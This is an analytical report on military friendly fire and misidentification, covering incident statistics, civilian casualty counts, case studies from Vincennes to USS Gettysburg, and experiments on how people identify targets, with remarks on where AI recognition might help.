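Shrader compiled the 58 ground incidents behind the army breakdown, in which poor coordination is a more common main cause than misidentification. The share caused mainly by misidentification varied widely by theatre. It was 12 of 18 incidents in Europe in the Second World War, none of 16 in the Pacific and 2 of 20 in Vietnam. Jungle incidents mostly happened because units lost track of one another. Shrader gave each incident a single main cause, but noted that misidentification played a part in many he had filed under coordination.

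The British laboratory's catalogue, which Syms describes, allows each incident to have several causes. It holds about 2,600 incidents, most from the twentieth century. Errors of command and control appear in 37% of them and failure to identify the target's physical features in 40%, and the two often occur in the same incident. The average is 1.5 causes per incident, which Syms thinks is far too low because analysts find more causes when they study a case in more depth.

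A friendly fire incident near Basra in March 2003 could reasonably be recorded as misidentification, lost position or poor coordination. A British tank commander saw hot spots, took them for enemy soldiers, got permission and fired. He had fired on other British tanks, and a second round killed two of their crew. Gadsden and Outteridge summarise the official inquiry, which found that the crew had not completed the identification procedure and that nobody had properly briefed the units on changed boundaries. The inquiry also found that the orientation of the crew's map, the gun position indicator and the laser range finder were inaccurate, and that accurate plotting would have shown the target to be on the friendly side of a canal.

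Other incidents have a clearer main cause, and the remedies have little in common:

- **Lost position.** In the Pacific and Vietnam, artillery observers often directed fire correctly relative to where they believed they were, but were wrong about where that was.
- **Bad settings.** In Vietnam an American battery aimed properly but used the wrong powder charge. Its shells fell on another American battery, which fired back accurately for over 20 minutes. The exchange caused 90 casualties.
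- **Poor fire discipline.** In August 1943 American and Canadian troops landed in fog on the Aleutian island of Kiska, which the Japanese had already left. By the next night 28 men were dead and 50 wounded. Mines and booby traps killed four; most of the others fell to their own side's guns.

Kiska is also an extreme case of a low base rate. There was no live enemy on the island, so every time a soldier judged a human figure hostile, it was a false alarm, however good his eyesight was.

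RAND, the American research organisation, studied 83 battalion-sized mock battles at the National Training Center, found 18 cases of friendly fire, and asked what information would have prevented each one. In half, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed the location of an individual stray vehicle, which is harder to supply. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were so close together that only an identification device would have been sure to help. Good recognition might have prevented many of the other cases too, but so would a shared map. The mix of causes depends on the terrain. Early data from a smaller American training area in Germany, which had hills for landmarks, suggested that misidentification mattered more there and disorientation less.

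### Weapons

Incident lists and casualty surveys differ on which weapons cause the most friendly fire. In Shrader's list, aircraft attacking ground troops account for 37% of incidents, artillery for 36% and ground troops firing directly on one another for 22%. In the two Pacific surveys, rifles caused the most friendly-fire casualties, at 29% in New Georgia and Burma and 24% on Bougainville, followed by artillery and mortars. Neither survey recorded any from aircraft bombs. The difference comes partly from the fighting itself and probably partly from how the data were collected. Histories recorded the bombing near Saint-Lô in July 1944, when bombers killed 111 of their own infantry in a day, but a rifleman's shooting of a returning patrol member is recorded only if somebody asks about every wound.

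The pattern had changed by the 1991 Gulf War. Of the 28 incidents on the Pentagon's list for that war, 16 were ground-to-ground and 9 air-to-ground. In many of them, tank or missile crews fired at vehicles they could see but mistook for Iraqi ones, several times at night or in rain. The list also includes three damaged American tanks that other American tanks deliberately destroyed to keep them from the enemy, so even a short official list depends on what its compilers counted as friendly fire.

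Whether AI image recognition can help depends partly on the weapon, because the weapon determines whether anyone looks at the target. A better classifier in a tank's sight could have helped in many of the 1991 cases, but image recognition could not have helped an artillery battery firing at coordinates unless there was a camera over the place where the shells would land.

### Civilians

Much less is known about how many civilians die because someone mistook them for fighters. In 2007 the *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the defence ministry did little to collate data on such deaths. When the committee asked for international figures, the ministry answered that reliable data on civilian casualties "is not and cannot be collected".

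Where official counts exist, they differ greatly from outside ones. The Cipher Brief reports that by late January 2019 the Pentagon had acknowledged killing 1,190 civilians in air strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while the monitoring group Airwars put the number at 7,200 or more. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, had earlier led the US military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study. According to Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international relations, Lewis found a similar gap in counts of drone strikes and attributed it to institutional culture and estimation methods.

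Any estimate of the share due to misidentification also depends on how the term is defined. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, separates five kinds of error in American counterterrorism strikes: misidentifying the target, failing to detect civilians nearby, secondary explosions, civilians entering the area after the weapon's release, and misjudging beforehand whether the expected harm was proportionate. A crew that takes a farmer for a fighter has misidentified him, while a crew that correctly identifies a fighter but does not notice the family in the next room has failed to detect civilians. Software that classifies people would not prevent the second error unless it also detected them. A study that counts both errors as misidentification will make it look much more common than a study that counts them separately.

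The gap between the counts then makes the share of deaths caused by misidentification very uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators traced a quarter of the 1,190 acknowledged deaths to misidentification. If Airwars is right about the total and its count includes those deaths, the share among all 7,200 could be anywhere from 4% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 6,010 people were also misidentified.

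The cases missing from official counts are probably not a random sample. A force that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will tend to record a dead fighter, so the mistake goes uncounted unless someone outside the force challenges it. A family killed beside a correctly identified target is harder to record as fighters. Official figures therefore probably understate misidentification more than other errors. Investigators also tend to work from the same kind of evidence as the crew did. *Mistakes in War* lists over-reliance on inadequate video among the faults of inquiries into civilian casualties.

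Outside groups also miss some deaths. War on the Rocks describes how an American soldier shot dead a man named Mohamed, who was with his son, because the company commander thought the two were planting a bomb. The press did not report the death, and no local or international organisation issued a statement. It is on record because of the military's own inquiry.

Lewis's most useful figure comes from military data on Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011. Lewis found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, as Common Dreams (2013) reports. Because this is a rate per engagement, it does not depend on how many strikes each kind of aircraft flew. It could still mislead if drones took on harder targets, and it does not show how many of the casualties were cases of mistaken identity.

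### Near misses and correct decisions

Some of the most informative events never enter a casualty count because nobody got hurt. During the 1991 war, a group of American tanks, told by radio that no friendly vehicles were ahead, destroyed two Iraqi tanks. Minutes later, two more vehicles appeared, moving the same way. One gunner noticed that their wheels looked hot in the thermal sight, like those of American infantry carriers, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were American scouts. The British catalogue has a field for near misses, but it can include only those that someone wrote down, and Syms found official records remarkably poor. Units avoid speculating about causes in their war diaries, and medical staff treat wounds without recording whose weapon caused them.

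The counts also leave out the military capability lost in avoiding mistakes. In Kosovo in 1999, British forces could not identify aircraft reliably enough, so they restricted two of their air defence missile systems to self-defence. The National Audit Office also reports the Ministry of Defence's estimate that a third system, Rapier, would work at only 25% of its capability under similar restrictions. Such a rule can bring friendly fire close to zero, but casualty counts don't include the enemy aircraft that crews would have had to let pass.

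The most important omission from the counts is the people whom someone examined and rightly left alone. Suppose two units each kill ten civilians by mistake, one after examining 1,000 civilians and the other after examining 100,000. Their casualty figures are identical, but their false-alarm rates are 1% and 0.01%. Human sentries don't record everyone they decide not to shoot. Software that scores each person in a video feed could record them all, including those it never flagged, which would give armies the denominator they have never had for calculating this rate. Someone would still have to find out afterwards who those people were.

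## Investigations of ships, aircraft and missile batteries that fired on friends

Investigators usually have to reconstruct the minutes before a launch to learn why a cruiser shot down the wrong aircraft. In four well-documented cases, people and machines divided the work of identification differently. In the first, a warship's crew reached the wrong conclusion from correct radar data. In the second, two pilots misjudged their targets despite flying close enough to look at them. In the third, a missile battery's software misclassified a jet. In the fourth, a cruiser's identification equipment had failed without its operators knowing.

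### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles so that one ship can track many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus left Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iranian fighters also used the airport. Seven minutes after the Airbus took off, the ship's missiles hit it.

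Aegis recorded its data and every button its operators pressed, so investigators could compare what the sensors registered with what the crew remembered. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew believed |
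|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off and heading towards the ship | Unidentified, assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | About 40 | Climbing, and answering IFF with a code that its own control tower had assigned | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing | An F-14, to be shot down at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | An F-14, but the captain held his fire |
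| 06:54 | About 9 | Climbing above 13,000 feet | An F-14 diving at the ship and gaining speed |

The F-14 label came from a single IFF reply. Military and civil aircraft both answer in Mode III, and the airliner did so throughout. One operator's console also picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. To query an aircraft, the operator set a "range gate", the band of distances from which the console would accept a reply, and he had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft. He had set it on Bandar Abbas, and signals near the sea surface were travelling unusually far that day, so the Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there rather than from the airliner. The console did not pick up the reply again, and the ship's main radar system never registered it. One officer suggested that the contact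 might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

The error over altitude is harder to explain. In the last half minute or so before the decision to fire, a petty officer reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Towards the end he was yelling. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same figures on his console but passed the report on without looking at them because he trusted the men who had made it. The large displays the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

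A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already certain of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the report itself as listing "stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" as possible causes. Three other crew members believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

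Captain William Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had told his superiors that he would engage at 20 miles, and his adviser urged him to. He waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, but his information got worse during the delay. At 20 miles he had the correct altitude, and at about 10 miles his adviser wrongly told him that the aircraft was diving.

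Two of the safeguards depended on the airliner behaving as expected. The Americans broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies but got no answer. The Navy had also sent its ships a timetable that included the flight, but the airliner took off 27 minutes late. It was flying three or four miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide, which Rogers thought unusual for an airliner. Nobody checked its altitude on a screen, although that was still possible.

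The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. If Crowe was right, the deeper fault was the default of assuming that an unidentified aircraft was hostile, which required an airliner's pilots to show they were harmless without knowing they were being watched.

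### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Fear and haste explain much less of this incident, because the helicopters were flying low and slowly and threatened nobody, and about eight minutes passed between the fighters' first radar contact and their missile launches.

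The US Air Force's accident investigation found that every means of identifying the helicopters had failed. The helicopters were answering IFF with the Mode I code for Turkey, where they had taken off, instead of the one for Iraq. In Mode IV, the encrypted mode, the lead fighter pilot got a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, which investigators could not fully explain. The helicopters' radios were incompatible with the fighters' secure ones, so the crews could not hear each other. The fighter pilots also believed they were the first aircraft into the zone that day, because the rules required fighters to sweep it before anyone else entered. In practice the army's helicopters were exempt, and they did not appear on the fighter pilots' flight schedule.

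The crew of an airborne radar aircraft (AWACS) was supervising the zone. They had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier and marked the helicopters as friendly on their screens. When the lead pilot reported his contacts, a controller first answered that the scope was clear, then confirmed radar returns at that spot. No one on the AWACS told the pilot that friendly helicopters were in the area.

The last safeguard was visual identification. The lead pilot made one fast pass and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet type that Iraq flew. Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks on stub wings resemble Hinds from some angles, and the pilots had trained with few pictures of them from above. The wingman made his own pass and radioed "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters. The leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds, but the wingman later testified that he had not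 identified them.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book on the case, the army officer and organisational scholar Scott Snook argues that each group had slowly adapted the written rules to its daily work, a process he calls "practical drift". The army's exemption and its use of the wrong code caused no trouble for years because the groups rarely depended on one another. On that day they did, and each assumed that the others were still following the written rules.

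### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot missile system does more of the identification itself. Its software classifies whatever its radar tracks, partly by speed and flight path, and the system can either recommend an engagement or fire automatically. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries in Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's instruments warned that a hostile radar had locked on. The missile injured nobody.

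The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried it by IFF and received no reply. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British board of inquiry concluded that the jet's IFF had probably lost power, and nothing indicated that the two airmen knew. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States, so it could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the airspace.

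The board also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Such broad criteria work like a low decision threshold, so the system misidentifies more friendly jets as missiles. Training made the problem worse because crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms.

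After the Tornado, commanders restricted automatic firing, but on 2 April a Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

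The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance in a 2005 summary. It found that Mode IV identification had performed very poorly, as in earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the way the system was operated, which was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attack the designers had planned for, but the 2003 war had nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

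When enemy targets are rare, even a low error rate can make friends a large share of those fired on. The batteries fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Yet two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which might look acceptable as a test result.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the army automated engagements and left operators to supervise them without the necessary expertise. A crew that has never seen the system fail cannot recognize a failure within a minute. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crews still went to war with what Hawley calls unwarranted and uncritical trust in it.

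### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected before a missile struck it. The other jet accelerated, and the second missile, whose motor had burned out, passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the cruiser targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

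The strike group had begun its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Gettysburg coordinated the group's air defence, but its crew had not helped plan the strike. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to hear that commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, and called his superiors to raise concerns.

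Link 16 and IFF should both have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., and the ship fired the missiles at 11:25 by the same clock. IFF had been failing intermittently. The screens sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, or failed to connect a reply with the right radar track. A Navy officer told reporters that the underlying fault, in how IFF worked with the Aegis software, affected other ships as well.

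The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its equipment.

The people at the screens did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew runs the battle, while the jets were on their way back. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Some of the crew thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed, which ruled out the most natural explanation for an unknown aircraft near the carrier, that it was friendly. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as saying that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The ship then classified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles.

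Once the missiles were in the air, several people realised something was wrong. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The launches were about a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

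A shout to stop is a weak safeguard because the person firing has to hear it and believe it. In 2004, American Army Rangers in Afghanistan killed Pat Tillman, a member of their own unit. Wilson and colleagues recount that he called out that he was friendly, but the gunfire drowned him out. He then set off a signal grenade, but the other Rangers still recognised their mistake too late.

Despite the broken equipment, the investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a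 lack of joint training and poor cohesion among the causes. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

### Recent cases without a full explanation

On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had hit the jets. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that analysts later concluded from imagery that a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had struck at least one of them. If so, the shooter may have been a pilot and not a ground battery, which would change the list of possible causes. Nobody has fully explained in public why the Kuwaitis misidentified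 the jets.

Even less is known about the F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The command has not said whether anything struck the jet, what type of aircraft targeted it, or what that aircraft's crew thought they were looking at. The pilot is in good condition, and a full investigation is under way.

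The opposite mistake, taking an enemy for a friend, may have happened at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers on 28 January 2024. In a preliminary account the next day, two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that the drone had flown in low while an American drone was returning, and that the defenders may have mistaken it for the American one and so not tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). The Washington Post later reported an early military assessment that the base had probably not detected the attacking drone.

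If the defenders saw the drone and mistook it for their own, they needed better identification or a stricter rule about returning aircraft. If they never saw it, a better classifier would not have helped, because they first needed a sensor that could detect a small object close to the ground.

### Sensors, time, expectation and trust

| Case | Evidence of identity | Time to decide | What the shooters expected | What they relied on |
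|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct radar track; one IFF reply, probably from another aircraft | Under 4 minutes | An Iranian attack | Colleagues' spoken reports |
| Black Hawks | Wrong or fleeting IFF replies; one fast look each | About 8 minutes | No friendly aircraft in the zone | The leader's eyesight and the wingman's apparent agreement |
| Patriot and the Tornado | No IFF reply; wrong automatic classification | About 1 minute | Iraqi missiles | The software's classification |
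| Gettysburg | Faulty IFF; unreliable Link 16 | Enough, according to investigators | Houthi missiles, and no jets still in the air | Equipment they thought was working |

Missing replies from friendly aircraft contributed to the attacks in three of these cases. The Black Hawks had the wrong code, the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and Gettysburg's screens did not reliably show replies. In each case the shooters saw what they would have seen if the aircraft had been hostile. A failed sensor that displays "no reply" instead of an error message gives people false evidence rather than prompting them to look elsewhere. The earliest sign of such a failure may be that friendly aircraft known to be in the air have stopped answering. The carrier's staff knew which jets they had launched, so routinely comparing that list with the IFF screen could have exposed Gettysburg's fault hours earlier.

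Time mattered less than the crews' own accounts suggest. A minute was probably too short for the Patriot operators to do much more than accept or reject a label. But the F-15 pilots had eight minutes, with no enemy shooting at them, and made the same kind of error. More time helps only if someone uses it to get evidence that could change the decision. The F-15 leader rightly used the time to look for himself, but he then treated an ambiguous radio call as a second opinion. Rogers waited while his information got worse.

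All of these crews had reason to expect an attack. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the end of 2024, and in 1988 American commanders had warned ships in the Gulf to expect something over the 4 July weekend. Experiments show that expectations shape what people see. The crews' mistake was to apply an expectation about the region to one particular aircraft. An Iranian attack was much more likely than usual that weekend in 1988, but the chance that any one aircraft on an airline route was an attacker remained low. The neighbouring Omani air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

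The crews also trusted different things, so no general advice to trust machines more or less would have prevented all four accidents. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe the screen over the shouting, but the Patriot crew went wrong by trusting its screen. Nearly all the checks that failed depended on the identification they were supposed to test. The adviser repeated the petty officer's report, the wingman's call seemed to repeat the leader's identification, and the Patriot crew had only the computer's classification and the lack of an IFF reply, which seemed to support it.

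AI software that compared spoken reports with the radar track could have alerted Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. Aboard Gettysburg, the same software would have received the faulty IFF feed, and a more accurate classifier might have labelled the jets hostile with greater confidence. Systems that recognise people can also fail without warning. If a camera network loses its link to a gallery of aid workers' photographs, it may return "no match" for everybody, and an aid worker will look like any other unknown person unless the operator can see that the gallery is missing.

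### What investigations cannot show

The main gap in accident reports is the lack of matching cases that ended well, since those would show which safeguards work. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting and related operations, and the fault between IFF and Aegis was not confined to Gettysburg, but only Gettysburg is known to have shot down an American jet. The fault alone therefore cannot fully explain the shootdown. Nobody has published how many other crews changed shift without hearing about the fault, or mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and caught the error in time.

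The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and followed the same airliner. Fogarty's investigators recorded that the captain of Sides judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because F-14s had little known ability to attack ships. He had some of the same evidence as the captain of Vincennes and reached the right conclusion, even allowing that the aircraft might be an F-14. But the airliner was not heading straight for his ship, and he was not in a gunfight. The comparison suggests that the F-14 label alone did not compel anyone to fire, though it does not show whether the captains acted differently because of their own judgment, the gunfight or the airliner's course.

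Hindsight is a problem even when the records are complete. Anyone who knows the aircraft was an Airbus will notice the civil IFF code and the steady climb, and will pay less attention to the many other signals the crew was handling. Investigators also choose how much hindsight to allow. Crist judged Rogers on the facts Rogers had personally received, and found his decision correct. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges on all the information available to him, and found his decision wrong. Rogers would probably have fared worse by the Gettysburg standard, because the officer beside him had the true altitude on a screen.

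Where an inquiry starts also affects what it concludes. Crowe began with the Iranian gunboats and held Iran principally responsible. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* begins earlier, with a captain who handled his ship aggressively and repeatedly lobbied for a bigger role than air defence. By that account, keeping the cruiser out of a gun battle beneath an airline route could have prevented the shootdown without any improvement to the displays.

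Armed forces usually investigate themselves, and not always well. *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), questioned the completeness and accuracy of the Army's inquiries into a 1991 Gulf War shooting that killed one American soldier and wounded another. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports that investigators never tried to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire, and that a military lawyer who reviewed the case thought one investigator had decided on the conclusion beforehand. Three of the men involved in the shooting received awards for valour based on misleading statements. In the Gettysburg case, the Navy published 152 pages but blacked out many of the conclusions, including any punishments.

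Early accounts are even less reliable. Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty found it had been climbing, inside the corridor and at a lower speed. Investigators could correct the account because the ship had recorded its data. Without the recordings, they would have had little reason to doubt the four crew members who remembered a descent.

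Good records would also let investigators study the cases that went well. If a recognition system stored its inputs, its labels, the state of its sensors and its operator's actions, investigators could find every time a friend's signal had failed and compare the cases that ended in a shot with those that did not.

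## Experiments on people identifying targets unaided

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, measured how well people tell friend from foe without an aid. Thirty people, mostly laboratory staff and students, played infantry soldiers in a modified computer game. Two hundred figures walked into view one at a time, and half were enemies. Friends wore Canadian camouflage, carried C7 rifles and walked away from the player. Enemies wore olive, carried AK-47s and walked towards the player. Friends and enemies also differed in whether they paused, and the players knew all four differences.

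The participants shot at more than 80% of the enemies and 15–25% of the friends. The friends included many whose features all matched the description. A hit rate of 85% with a false-alarm rate of 20% gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9, well below the 3.29 of the detector in the invented district. The participants were civilians at a screen, so the figures are weak evidence about trained infantry. It is still fairer to compare an AI system with people's measured performance than with a perfect sentry.

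### How much detail the eye needs

An observer looking through a night sight or drone camera may not be able to see a uniform or a rifle. Estimates of what is visible usually start from the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson worked out for the US Army in 1958. Johnson showed observers models of military vehicles and a standing soldier through night-vision equipment, along with striped patterns of the same contrast. For each task, he found how many pairs of dark and light stripes had to be distinguishable across the target's narrowest dimension for observers to succeed half the time.

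| Task | Line pairs, average target | Line pairs, standing soldier | Range for a person, example camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something is there | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1,220 m |
| Recognition: it is a person, or a tank | 4.0 | 3.8 | 480 m |
| Identification: it is a particular type | 6.4 | 8.0 | 230 m |

The last column assumes a hypothetical camera that spreads 640 pixels over five degrees, a person half a metre wide, and two pixels per line pair. Between 480 and 1,220 metres, its operator will often see that something is there but be unable to tell that it is a person. In combat identification terms, Johnson's "recognition" and "identification" are both classification, because neither shows whose side the target is on.

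Engineers later fitted a curve to extend the criteria beyond the 50% point. If r is the number of line pairs available divided by the number needed for 50% success, the probability of success is

P = rᴱ / (1 + rᴱ), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Twice the required detail gives about 95% success, and half of it gives about 11%.

The object in a man's hands often distinguishes a fighter from a farmer. If Johnson's average held for a rifle 8 centimetres deep, the operator of the example camera would recognise the rifle half the time at about 70 metres, far shorter than the range for recognising the person.

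The criteria are a rough guide because the detail an observer needs depends on what the target could be confused with. For example, telling a tank from a truck takes less detail than telling two similar tanks apart. Contrast also matters, and the US Army's night-vision laboratory has since adopted a measure that takes more account of it. In thermal images, a vehicle's appearance also changes with how recently its engine ran and how much sun it has had, so an observer who learned its shape from daylight photographs may not recognize it.

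### Which cues people use

Bryant and Smith also tested the effect of misleading cues. In eight of the ten rounds, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature belonging to the other side. Neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate changed reliably. Hit rates fell somewhat when some enemies wore the friendly uniform or carried the friendly rifle, but the drop was reliable only when compared with the final round, not the first.

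They concluded that players became readier to shoot when some enemies looked like friends, and more cautious when some friends looked like enemies. Their formula implies the opposite. They calculated bias as −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive when someone shoots rarely, but they interpreted positive scores as eagerness to shoot. Read correctly, the scores are easily explained by players letting some of the disguised enemies go. Bryant's earlier summary of the project also reported that false alarms rose when friends had enemy features, but the full report does not support this.

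Some people identify soldiers by a simple rule based on one telling feature, such as the uniform, while others weigh several cues together. For *Combat Identification Decision Making*, Bryant (2010) ran two experiments in which people learned by trial and error to sort pictures of soldiers into friend and foe, sometimes while doing a second task. The second task slowed them down, especially those who relied on a simple rule, but it did not change how many people used each method. Earlier experiments had found that most people choose the simple rule when one cue is both conspicuous and reliable, which is sensible unless an enemy copies that cue.

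### Less time to look

Accuracy rises with viewing time and then levels off. Psychologists often describe this with a curve that Wayne Wickelgren set out in 1977:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

Here λ is the best sensitivity the observer can reach with that image, δ is the time before any useful information arrives, during which the observer is guessing, and β is how quickly accuracy climbs after that. The table uses invented values of λ = 3.29, δ = 0.3 seconds and β = 2 per second.

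| Viewing time | d′ | Friends shot, if the observer insists on hitting 95% of enemies | Enemies hit, if the observer insists on shooting only 5% of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.08 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 second | 2.48 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 seconds | 3.18 | 6% | 94% |

Haste therefore makes it harder to avoid both wrongly shooting and wrongly holding fire, but the observer's priorities, not haste itself, determine which error becomes more common. A soldier who thinks the other person is about to fire will probably protect himself first. The levelling-off also means that looking longer at the same image eventually stops helping.

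Laboratory tasks often build in a priority, such as speed over accuracy. In *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) showed each picture for half a second and displayed "too slow" when a participant took longer than that to respond to an armed person. Not answering counted as holding fire, so participants who hesitated missed targets, and the obvious way to avoid the message was to respond sooner, on less evidence.

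Stress can have a similar effect even when there is time. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) reviewed research showing that people under stress focus on what seems central and screen out the rest. They suggest that a frightened soldier may start looking for reasons to fire instead of reasons not to.

### Briefings and the share of enemies

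Greitzer and Andrews give the example of a pilot who is told that only the enemy is north of a river, and may then fire too early at the first thing he sees there. It is rational for him to lower his threshold for firing somewhat, since the best threshold depends on the base rate of enemies. But the briefing may be wrong or out of date, and a pilot who has already lowered his threshold is less able to discover the error.

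Greitzer and Andrews's paper is a review and a research agenda, and its evidence that expectation causes friendly fire comes largely from accounts of incidents, which they warn may be unreliable. Experiments give weaker support than those accounts suggest. In a Canadian study that Bryant summarises, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some rounds they read that there was a general threat in the area. In those rounds they reported more people as hostile and their false alarms rose marginally, but their hit rate did not change significantly. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but each reservist met only 24 people outside the baseline rounds, too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

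In Britain, Dean and Handley built expectation into a computer model of one observer approaching one object. The observer starts with a belief about what is there, takes repeated glimpses, and changes his mind only when the evidence outweighs his bias towards that belief. He stops when he is sure enough, too stressed or out of time. The model can reproduce misidentifications, but in 2006 its relationships were theoretical, and trials of how briefings affect friendly fire had not yet been run. A later paper, Dean, Vincent and colleagues' *Representing a Combat ID Analysis Tool within an Agent Based Constructive Simulation*, still described a single decision maker in a static setting.

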